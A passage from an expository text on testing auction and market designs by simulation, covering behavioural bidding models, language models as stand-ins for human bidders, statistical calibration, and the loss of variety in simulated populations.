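The team varied station values widely but barely varied how owners bid. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for an owner of one station if the auction has no VHF options. It isn't once those options are added, and nobody knows what the equilibrium is then. In the real auction, only 52 per cent of bids to move into the lower VHF channels succeeded, and 13 per cent of bids for the upper ones. Some owners might therefore have gained by bidding for a VHF channel before its price made that the best immediate choice.

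The comparison with and without VHF thus relies on an assumption that is much safer for the UHF-only version. Under the cash-flow model, the ranking would reverse if strategic bidding raised the cost of the VHF version by more than 23 per cent relative to the UHF-only version. The 13.5 per cent increase that Doraszelski and colleagues attributed to withholding would not be enough, but their estimate does not cover strategies that exploit the VHF options.

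In the companion chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues suggest using methods from behavioural game theory to fit models of bidding behaviour to data. A tester could then vary behaviour as systematically as this team varied values.

### Profit or return on investment

Changing what bidders want can also change a ranking. Advertisers often give a specialist bidding company a fixed budget and want all of it spent. They judge the company by return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) studies how this goal affects the seller's revenue.

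In a second-price auction, truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy, because winning gives a positive return whenever the price is below the bidder's value. In a first-price auction, bidders who want a high return shade their bids more.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Average profit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 50% |
| 25 | 25% | 18.75 | 75% |

A bidder who maximises profit prefers the bid of 50, and one who maximises return prefers 25.

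The researchers simulated auctions with three bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1. They computed the equilibrium and ran a learning algorithm, Exp3, for ten million rounds. Exp3 gradually shifts towards bids that have earned more, but keeps trying others. Each learner received only its own results. The table shows the seller's average revenue.

| Bidders maximise | First-price, equilibrium | Second-price, equilibrium | First-price, learners | Second-price, learners |
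|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.496 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| Return on investment | 0.344 | 0.502 | 0.350 | 0.486 |
| Value per dollar spent, within a budget | 0.544 | 0.555 | 0.538 | 0.551 |

The choice of auction format makes no real difference if bidders maximise profit, but if they maximise return on investment, equilibrium revenue is 31 per cent lower in the first-price auction. With two bidders, revenue can fall by 30 per cent even if only one has this goal. The gap narrows as more bidders join.

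Bichler and colleagues also re-examined an earlier claim that first-price auctions earn less because learning programs end up bidding in a way that resembles collusion. Banchio and Skrzypacz had found this with two identical programs that used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each bid is worth. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the result, but it depended on initial estimates higher than any payoff the programs could get. When the estimates started at zero and the programs kept experimenting at a constant rate, they reached equilibrium. A Q-learning program also bid much higher against a rival that used a different learning algorithm, Exp3.

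Bidding companies keep their algorithms and goals secret, so a tester can't look up which row of the table applies. Some real bidders also erred in the opposite direction, like the companies that shaded too little after the switch to first-price rules. A tester who considers all these behaviours plausible can't robustly rank the two formats.

### Models of imperfect reasoning

Experimental economists have developed other alternatives to equilibrium play. In a quantal response equilibrium, people make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual version, the probability of choosing bid *b* is

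*P*(*b*) = *e*^(*λu*(*b*)) / Σ *e*^(*λu*(*b′*)), summed over all possible bids *b′*.

Here *u*(*b*) is the average gain from bid *b*, given that rivals make mistakes in the same way, and *λ* measures precision. Suppose an advertiser can gain 2.4 cents on average with one bid or 2 cents with another. She picks the better bid 60 per cent of the time if *λ* is 1, and 98 per cent of the time if it is 10.

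Level-*k* models instead assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 bidder bids at random or truthfully. A level-1 bidder chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 bidder the best reply to level 1, and so on. In *Behaviorally Optimal Auction Design*, Crawford, Kugler and colleagues (2009) cite estimates from auction experiments in which about 60 per cent of subjects were level-1 bidders who expected their rivals to bid at random. They prefer level-*k* to quantal response for design, partly because anyone testing a quantal response model has little to guide their choice of error pattern.

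In one of their examples, two bidders have values between 1 and 5,000, but about half of all values are below 2 and only 1 per cent are above 100. A level-1 bidder who expects her rival to bid at random thinks her chance of winning is proportional to her bid, so she bids half her value, or 50 if her value is 100. In equilibrium, she would bid about 4.65 with that value, because she would know that her rival's value is probably low.

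A second-price auction raises about 2 on average under either model, because truthful bidding is dominant. A first-price auction also raises about 2 in equilibrium, but it raises 7.5 with two of these level-1 bidders. Such pairs make up about a third of all pairs, so the first-price auction would average 2.5 even if every other pair paid nothing. The two auctions therefore tie in equilibrium, but the first-price auction raises more under level-*k*.

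With a different distribution of values, the second-price auction raises more revenue. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that a value is below *v* is *v*², so that high values are common. In the first-price auction, two of the same level-1 bidders again bid half their values, which is now too low. That auction raises 0.40 on average, and the second-price auction raises 0.53.

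A designer who searches for the best auction under one behavioural model may exploit that model's mistakes. Crawford and colleagues describe an auction in which only a bid of exactly 1 can win. The winner pays nothing if the rival bids less, but a huge price if both bid 1. Level-1 bidders assume that their rival bids at random and so has no chance of bidding exactly 1. Both therefore bid 1, and in the model the seller can earn as much as she likes from them. Real bidders would probably stay away, and some experiments cast doubt on whether people reason in levels in auctions at all.

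### Agreement between models with a common flaw

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Suppose a tester has no initial view about which of two rules is better, and each of her models ranks them correctly 80 per cent of the time. If two models err independently and agree, her confidence should rise to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent. If a shared assumption about bidding determines both answers, the second model adds no evidence and her confidence should stay at 80 per cent.

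Changing the behavioural model can reverse a mechanism ranking, as it did in d'Eon and colleagues' clock auction. A rule change moved revenue in one direction under myopic bidding and in the opposite direction under the learned equilibria. A tester who kept every bidder myopic could have added many more value models and still got the same wrong answer with each one.

Models that share a flaw can still be useful when their rankings differ. One plausible value model that reverses a ranking is enough to show that it is not robust, as happened with population scoring. Some rankings also depend little on the shared assumption. In the UHF-only auction, the owner of a single station does best to bid truthfully whichever solver the FCC uses, so the solver comparison is fairly safe for such owners. The rule change in the clock auction worked largely by changing how bidders behaved, so the assumption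 about bidding was critical.

A tester can also relax the assumption gradually. D'Eon and colleagues suggest restricting simulated bidders to a few simple rules but letting each bidder depart from them up to a fixed number of times per auction. If bidders gain almost nothing from one or two departures, the simple rules are probably adequate for the modelled game. If allowing a single departure changes the mechanism ranking, the ranking depended on the restriction.

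## Language models as stand-ins for human participants

Nobody writes down a language model's bidding rule, so a tester has to compare the model's bids with people's to find out whether it bids as they do. Laboratory auctions suit this comparison because economists have spent decades recording how people's bids differ from what theory predicts.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, revised September 2026) ran five models through seven auction settings in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and Llama-3-8B is a small model. In each auction, three copies of one model bid against each other. Each copy received the rules, its value for the item or an estimate of that value,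 and an instruction to maximise expected profit.

Published experiments rarely include individual bids, so the researchers rebuilt the human benchmarks from summary statistics. One experiment reported that about 50 per cent of bids were truthful and 40 per cent were too high. The researchers simulated bidders in those proportions, with the other 10 per cent bidding too low, and matched the size of the overbids to the reported average. They consider the rebuilt benchmarks good enough to show which auctions people find harder, but not to measure precisely how far off people's bids are. Some of the human auctions had five or ten bidders instead of three.

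To compare settings, they used a scaled deviation:

deviation = 100 × (average distance between a bid and the theoretical bid) / (average theoretical bid)

In a first-price auction with three bidders and values from 0 to 49, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of a bidder's value, or 16.3 on average. If bids differ from the equilibrium bid by 4 on average, the deviation is about 24 per cent of the average equilibrium bid.

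| Deviation from theory (%) | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related private values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock, related private values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
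| Open clock, related private values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

A dash means that the model produced fewer than ten usable bids.

The models' errors differ in size from people's, and no model falls within the human range of uncertainty in more than two of the five private-value settings. The errors often differ in direction too. In the second-price auction with private values, about 92 per cent of people's untruthful bids are above their value, while 81 per cent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's are below it. Only Claude mostly bids too high, as people do.

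The three large models without extended reasoning do better at ranking the settings by difficulty. The five private-value settings form ten pairs. GPT-4o orders eight pairs as people do and reverses two, for a rank correlation of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. A random ordering would do at least as well 12 per cent of the time, so this figure alone is modest evidence. But one of the reversals involves two settings that people find almost equally hard, and Claude and Gemini each have correlations of 0.67 on the four settings where they produced enough bids. All three models also deviate more in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do.

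A seller cannot infer a ranking by revenue from this ranking by difficulty. In the earlier example of two bidders with values up to 100, a first-price auction raises 33.3 in equilibrium. A second-price auction raises 36.7 if bidders bid 10 per cent above their values, but 30 if they bid 10 per cent below. The direction of the deviation therefore determines which format raises more. Since people tend to bid too high in second-price auctions and GPT-4o tends to bid too low, a seller who ranked formats by the revenue from GPT-4o's bids could choose the format that raises less from people.

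Shah and colleagues also tested whether the models respond to changes that affect people. People bid more truthfully when an experimenter describes a second-price auction as a rising clock, without changing the rules. With this description, GPT-4o's deviation from truthful bidding fell from 11.8 to 6.2 per cent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1, but Gemini's rose from 5.0 to 9.3. The researchers point out that Gemini was already close to truthful, which would explain why it didn't improve but not why its deviation nearly doubled.

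The researchers also ran a simulated online marketplace, with GPT-4o as the only model. In 19 of the 30 auctions that ended at a fixed time, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period. This happened in 2 of the 30 auctions where a late bid would extend the auction. Economists had found the same contrast between eBay and the early Amazon auctions.

Outside auctions, language models can fail to match people even on which of two games draws the larger offer. The ultimatum game is a dictator game in which the other player can reject the division, leaving both with nothing. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), people typically give 20 to 30 per cent in the dictator game and offer 40 to 50 per cent in the ultimatum game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found that only 5 of 10 language models offered more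 in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

Shah and colleagues recommend checking that each of several models reproduces known human orderings, using those models to screen designs, and then testing the best designs on people. Their GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar human study.

### Why a better bidder can be a worse stand-in

GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory recommends in the private-value auctions, so its errors can't show which auctions people will find harder. Its rank correlation with people was −0.33, but this figure reflects tiny differences between errors that were all close to zero. In the clock auctions, it output the dominant strategy but never completed the bidding procedure.

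The model was more informative where it still made mistakes. In common-value auctions, it suffered the winner's curse, and its deviation was about twice as large in the first-price auction as in the second-price one. As models improve, they will probably make human-like mistakes in fewer mechanisms.

Other studies support this concern, though not uniformly. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), people chose the equilibrium action less often as games became more complex, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was almost as strong for most of the models (−0.40 to −0.42), but only −0.18 for a reasoning model, GPT-OSS. Yet in games with several equilibria, GPT-OSS coordinated about as often as people did, while the other models coordinated much less often. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that larger models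 reason more steps ahead and, beyond a certain size, move towards equilibrium and away from human behaviour.

The strongest recent models are even closer to equilibrium. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had ten models play 27 games against exactly computed equilibrium strategies. One model almost always chose an equilibrium action. But where the equilibrium requires players to randomise, none did so in the right proportions, and when GPT-6 Astra was given the same request ten times, its answer varied in only 9 per cent of cases. Such a model therefore doesn't behave like a varied group of people or play the full equilibrium.

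Part of the problem may come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, conclude that this stage moves models away from human behaviour. A designer who wants human errors may therefore have to ask for them explicitly or train a model on human choices, because a model that plays close to equilibrium adds little to what an equilibrium solver already provides.

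### The 11–20 game

In 2012, the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a game to measure how many steps ahead people reason. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. A player who doesn't think about the other might ask for 20. Someone who expects that would ask for 19, someone who expects 19 would ask for 18, and so on. In their "cycle" variant, a player also gets the bonus for asking for 20 when the other asks for 11.

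| Request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 11–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, both versions (%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| People, basic game (%) | 6 | 12 | 30 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| People, cycle variant (%) | 13 | 47 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, gave the basic game to eight models 1,000 times each. Most of the models mainly chose 19 or 20, while people most often chose 17 or 18. GPT-3.5's answers were more spread out than people's. Some models got the rules wrong, for example by treating the bonus as going to the player who asked for one more.

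Some models also changed their answers when asked the question in Chinese instead of English, or when told to act as a "rational" player. Giving the models the demographic details of 143 real people did not make their answers more humanlike. When given sample answers, the models mostly copied them.

The cycle variant is particularly relevant to mechanism design. It changes a rule without changing the equilibrium, but the share of people who chose 19 rose from 12 to 47 per cent. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the two most advanced models in the study, did not change their answers.

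Gao and colleagues collected these answers in early 2024, and later work shows that better instructions can help. In *General Social Agents* (2025, revised March 2026), Manning and Horton found that GPT-4o chose 19 in 87 per cent of runs without special instructions. They told different copies to reason different numbers of steps ahead, and chose the mixture of copies that best fitted the human answers to the basic game. A standard measure of the distance between the model's answers and the human answers fell from 2.7 to 0.3. With the same mixture, the distance in the cycle variant fell from 0.95 to 0.28.

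The comparison used copies of the model that each always picked one number. The right mixture of these copies matched the basic game perfectly but did worse than the unaided model on the variants. Replaying old bids under a new payment rule fails in the same way.

Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 related games with different ranges, bonuses and rules, and drew 1,500 at random for 4,500 people to play. In the average game, the instructed copies assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as the unaided model did, and 1.38 times as much as an equilibrium prediction did. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the average game in the whole family.

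In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used data from these games to write short profiles of how earlier players behaved, such as how closely they followed the payoffs. They scored each simulation on a scale where 0 matches random choices and 100 matches another sample of people. On 884 new versions of the game, the profiles raised the score from 12.2 to 73.5. A simulation can score well on average and still be wrong about individual rules.

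That score pooled all the versions with the same type of bonus. Within each version, the simulation without profiles did better. The profiles had improved the overall mix of requests but not the predictions of which rules would produce them, and a designer comparing two rules needs those predictions. Using profiles from this game to simulate a different one, in which players contribute to a shared fund, gave a score of −68, compared with −1 without profiles.

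### Experiments the model has already read about

To check whether models had memorised an experiment from their training text, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to recite the instructions of two games. The models were correct 75 to 100 per cent of the time for the "beauty contest", in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, but almost never for the 11–20 game. Gao and colleagues suspect that memorisation partly explains why earlier studies found that language models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest.

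The recital test can't rule out memory, because a model might know an experiment's typical results but not its exact wording. The match with eBay and Amazon could come from memory, since economists published that comparison in 2002. Memory is a less likely explanation for the second-price auction results, because textbooks report that people bid too high in these auctions, and a model repeating the literature would not have bid too low.

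Predictions are more convincing when tested on studies published after the model's training ended. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, many of them published after its training ended. Their results support using language models to predict effects in survey experiments, but survey respondents, unlike bidders in an auction, don't have to anticipate what rivals will do.

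### Two ways to justify the inference

In a "validate-then-simulate" approach, researchers show that a language model matches people in some settings and then use it in place of people in related ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach can be useful for exploration but can't guarantee an unbiased answer.

A language model can have a small average error and still misestimate the difference between two mechanisms, because its errors may depend on the mechanism. If a model bids 2 too high in one auction format and 2 too low in another, its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between the formats is off by 4. If the model has memorised some experiments, its accuracy on those may also exaggerate its accuracy on new ones.

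The largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues discuss covers 156 published studies. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people.

If a designer screened 100 rule changes, of which 20 really affect people, a model with those rates would flag 16 of those 20 and 66 of the 80 that have no effect. Only about a fifth of the flagged changes would have a real effect, which is no better than picking changes at random. The two rates are the highest that any model reached, so they may come from different models, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect real effects. Still, a significant result in simulated data is weak evidence on its own.

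Statistical calibration uses people to measure the model's error and then removes it:

estimate = average model answer in a large sample + average of (human answer − model answer) in a shared sample

Suppose a designer wants to estimate the average human bid in a second-price auction. In 10,000 simulated cases, the model bids 45 on average. The designer also recruits 100 people and gives the model the same values and instructions as each of them. In these 100 cases, people bid 54 on average and the model bids 46. Adding the difference to the model's average from the simulated cases gives an estimate of 45 + (54 − 46) = 53.

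The people's bids alone would have given an estimate of 54. The model bid slightly more in the shared sample than in the large one, which suggests that these 100 people happened to have slightly high values. The calculation corrects for this.

The benefit depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 for human bids, 26 for the model's bids and 12 for the gap between them. Adding the model then cuts the standard error of the estimate from 3.0 to 1.2, about what 600 people would give without it. Much of the gain in this example comes from knowing the bidders' values, so an ordinary regression of bids on values might do as well. If the gap instead had a standard deviation of 35, adding the model would raise the standard error to 3.5. Newer versions of the method avoid this by giving the model less weight when it predicts badly.

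So far, adding simulated answers to human data has improved precision only slightly in practice. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when combining the two improves precision and provide software for dividing a budget between people and simulated answers.

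The method works even if the model is badly biased, but it has assumptions of its own:

- The two samples come from the same population and the same situations, or the researcher can reweight them to match.
- The model did not train on either sample.
- The human sample is large enough to estimate the average gap reliably.

### Calibration under new rules

The first assumption fails for a new mechanism if all the human data come from the old one. The calculation then takes the gap between people and the model under the old rules and adds it to the model's answers under the new rules, although the gap may have changed.

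The auction results show how large the mistake could be. In the second-price auctions with related values, GPT-4o bid about 12 per cent below value on average, while people in one of the benchmark experiments bid about 8 per cent above. To close this gap, a tester would raise GPT-4o's bids by about 20 per cent of the average value, or 4.9 when values average 24.5. But in first-price auctions GPT-4o already bids too high, and its bids deviate from the equilibrium about as much as people's do. Its deviation there averages about 4.5, so adding 4.9 would roughly double the error.

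Manning and Horton suggest that language models are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique than older simulations, because a model can read a new rule and reason about it. GPT-4o's response to the clock description supports this, but GPT-4's answers didn't change in the cycle variant, which is evidence against it. Even a model that responds to a new rule may not respond as people would.

The safest remedy is to have some people try the new mechanism and use them as the shared sample. This may cost less than a full experiment, but the result still applies only to similar people in a similar setting.

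A designer with many candidate rules could follow Manning and Horton and test a random selection of them with people. This would show how accurate the model is on average across the candidates. It would be weaker evidence of the model's accuracy for the rule with the highest simulated revenue, because picking the highest figure favours rules whose revenue the model overestimates. The designer should therefore test the chosen rule separately.

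### Models trained on human choices

Further training on human data could bring back the errors that capable models no longer make. The best-known example of such training is Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), its developers trained it on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological tasks. Centaur then predicted people's choices better than models designed for individual tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) adds that it did so for people whose data were not in the training set, and that it generalised to unfamiliar tasks.

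In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The training improved their best model's match with human answers by 36 per cent in studies that were not in its training data. These results are a good reason to try such training on auction data.

Gao and colleagues had an early version of Centaur play the 11–20 game, and its answers varied but were still unlike people's. They also trained GPT-4o on the choices and reasons in Arad and Rubinstein's paper, after which its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones. This shows that the model could learn the published answers, but not that it could predict what people would do if the game's bonus changed.

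*Not Even Wrong* objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. A designer may not care how a model works if its predictions are right, but the objection matters more when the rules change. If a model has learned only which choices people made, there is no particular reason to expect it to predict how those choices will change. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recommends examining the training data closely before interpreting such a model's success. For an auction, the most useful test would be to exclude every experiment with one format from the training data, then check whether the model can predict how people bid in that format.

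## Lost variety in simulated populations

Simulated bidders can have the right average bid and still give the wrong revenue, because an auction's price depends on how much bidders differ. Distributional fidelity means that simulated behaviour matches human behaviour in spread, tails and clusters as well as on average. A population played by a language model can fall short in three ways:

- Too little variation within a person. A real seller might set a minimum price of 20 one week and 45 the next, while a simulated one sets the same price every week.
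- Too little variation between people. Real bidders range from cautious to reckless, while simulated ones may all be moderately cautious.
- Shared errors. If one model plays every bidder and misreads a rule, every bidder misreads it in the same way.

A histogram of all the bids doesn't show how much of the variation is within bidders and how much is between them. Suppose ten bidders meet in ten weekly auctions, and nobody may win more than three. If the bidders differ but each bids the same amount every week, the limit stops the highest bidder after three weeks. If the bidders are all alike and each one's bids vary from week to week, the histogram can look the same, but the limit will stop somebody in only about one in eight such series.

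Shared errors make a large simulation less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of any two copies of a model have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* copies' answers is only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging 1,000 copies is about as precise as averaging ten independent answers. Shared errors are realistic only in a market whose real participants also rely on one model.

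### Why a correct average is not enough

Suppose truthful bidders in a second-price auction have values spread evenly from 0 to 1. With *n* bidders, revenue averages (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). If a simulation spreads the values evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 instead, the average value is still 0.5, but average revenue changes unless *n* = 3.

| Bidders | Revenue, values from 0 to 1 | Revenue, values from 0.25 to 0.75 |
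|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.659 |

The simulated revenue is 25 per cent too high with two bidders, exactly right with three, and 12.5 per cent too low with five. A tester who checked average revenue only in three-bidder auctions would therefore miss these errors. The simulation also shows only half the true revenue gain from attracting more bidders.

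Rare behaviour can matter even more. Suppose a winner may withdraw without penalty, which cancels the sale, and one bidder in a thousand deliberately spoils the auction by bidding more than anyone else and then withdrawing. An auction with 1,000 bidders will include at least one spoiler 63 per cent of the time. If ordinary bids average 50 and a spoiler bids 100, a simulation that leaves spoilers out will understate the average bid by only 0.05, but it will predict that every sale goes through.

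### Right effects, wrong distributions

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 language models the instructions from nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, such as ordering stock, forecasting demand and bidding. Recent replications by other researchers provided good human data for comparison. The larger models often reproduced the effects the experiments were designed to detect. Qwen 2.5 72B reproduced them in seven of the nine experiments, but the smallest Qwen model did in only three.

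The distributions matched less well. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the answers in one set to turn it into the other. For the squeezed values above, it is 0.125, even though the averages are equal. All 11 models showed substantial gaps. For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the better models, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70 per cent of the distance in four experiments. In two others, including a first-price auction, the main problem was the difference in averages.

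The models had the most trouble when participants had to learn from each other. In one experiment, four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and a long wait may mean that better-informed customers liked it. When the wait was three weeks, DeepSeek-V3's uninformed customers bought 0.7 per cent of the time if nobody was informed, and 89.1 per cent of the time if others might be informed. This near-unanimous switch could suggest a sharp tipping point even if a more varied population would respond gradually.

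*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) examines an experiment in which people acted as sellers in second-price auctions. In each of 60 rounds, a seller set a reserve price between 0 and 100 and then learned her profit. The researchers ran 40 copies of each model, giving each copy the demographic profile of a real participant.

| | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Highest reserve price | Average profit |
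|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 100 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 80 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 75 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 60 | 34.1 |

The models varied less than people, both within and between sellers. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the price sequences from different runs had correlations above 0.99. The models' average profits were all within about 5 per cent of people's, so a tester who compared only profits would have missed the difference in behaviour.

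Newer models still vary too little when they simulate one person. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six of them on a game in which one player earns more when the two players' choices match and the other earns more when they differ. In the simplest version, each player has two actions and, in equilibrium, chooses each half the time. In all 1,440 of its replies in the matching role, Gemma 4 31B chose whichever action the instructions listed first. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360.

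Foster swapped the order of the actions in half of the prompts, so the models still chose each action about half the time overall. Anyone who saw only the totals would have thought the models were randomising well. The models share this habit of choosing by position, so if every simulated player sees the same order, nearly all of them will make the same choice. Foster also told the models to choose an action with a stated probability, from 1 to 99 per cent. None did so reliably without a random-number tool.

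Many researchers don't check for lost variety. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 papers from leading conferences or with many citations. All fourteen that compared their simulations with human data checked averages, but only nine checked variance. Seven of those nine found less variance in the simulations than among people. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text, which pulls a model towards an "average persona".

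Simulated populations often lose variety, but not always. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared simulated and human survey answers in four datasets. In three of them, the typical standard deviation of the simulated answers was 49, 58 and 63 per cent of the human figure. In the fourth, a political survey, it was 99 per cent.

### How similar different models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, doubt that a tester could restore the variety found among people by using many models, because different models give similar answers. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar two answers were with a program that converts text into numbers. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from the same model had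 an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. Their baseline was pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the better baseline explains much of the similarity but not all of it.

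Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. People often compare time to a river too. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers but dropped the attempt because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, gave 23 models 390 prompts in 13 languages and compared the variety in the models' answers with the variety in answers that volunteers had written for an existing dataset. Average similarity was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from two different models, and 0.657 for answers from two different people. By this measure, using different models recovers about half of the variety lost by using one model instead of different people.

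This is good evidence that repeated answers from one model are too alike. There is weaker evidence that answers from different models are more alike than answers from different people. Each prompt had only about three human answers, which were on average a quarter as long as the models' answers. The researchers checked whether length affected the same-model result, but not whether it affected the comparison between models.

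Models that write similar text can still bid differently. In Shah and colleagues' second-price auctions, GPT-4o mostly bid below its value, while Claude mostly bid above its value. A tester who wants to mix models should check whether they make the same errors in the auction being tested.

### Whether the remedies restore variety or add noise

Random noise can produce the right distribution of bids without the right link between bids and values. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction are each equally likely to value a painting at 40 or 60, and both bid truthfully. Revenue averages 45. If simulated bidders instead toss a coin to choose between bidding 40 and 60, the distribution of bids and the average revenue are the same. But in a quarter of the simulated auctions, the painting goes to the bidder who values it less, which never happens when both bid truthfully.

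**Sampling settings.** The simplest remedy is to raise the model's temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often. Zhang and colleagues tuned this and related settings for Qwen 2.5 32B and reduced the distance between its answers and human answers by 12 to 76 per cent, depending on the experiment. But above a temperature of 1.5, the model often failed to produce usable answers. The best settings also differed between experiments, so a tester would need human data to find them. Feng and colleagues found that varying the temperature from 0 to 1 made no difference to their simulated sellers.

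When a higher temperature widens the spread of a model's choices, the added variety may be mostly noise. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that raising the temperature scatters a model's choices around a single depth of reasoning. Human choices, by contrast, vary partly because some people reason further ahead than others.

**Personas.** A tester can also give each copy a persona, a description of a particular person. This creates lasting differences between simulated people, but little variation within each one. In *Stable Personas* (2026), differences between repeated conversations with the same persona accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. When people in one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 39 per cent of the variation around each question's average did not persist. The two figures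 measure different things, but they suggest that personas are more consistent than people.

Personas also often differ from each other in the wrong ways. In the same dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that most of the lasting differences between people were specific to particular questions, and that detailed personas captured only about a tenth of them. The wording of the request can also reduce variety. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires. When told to answer as a typical human, the models gave answers that differed less from each other overall.

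**Training on human answers.** In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, further training on human answers raised the typical spread of a model's answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human figure, but made other things worse. The average error in the model's estimate of each question's mean rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the model captured less of how particular people differed. Someone testing a sealed-bid auction among anonymous bidders may not need to know which person makes which bid, but she still needs the right averages and the right link between bidders' values and their bids.

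**Mixing models.** Combining models or settings can add real differences in strategy. In the level-*k* study, a model's size determined how many steps ahead it reasoned, so a mix of sizes should include several depths of reasoning. But the tester decides how many copies of each model or setting to include, and there is no reason to expect equal numbers to match the mix of strategies among people.

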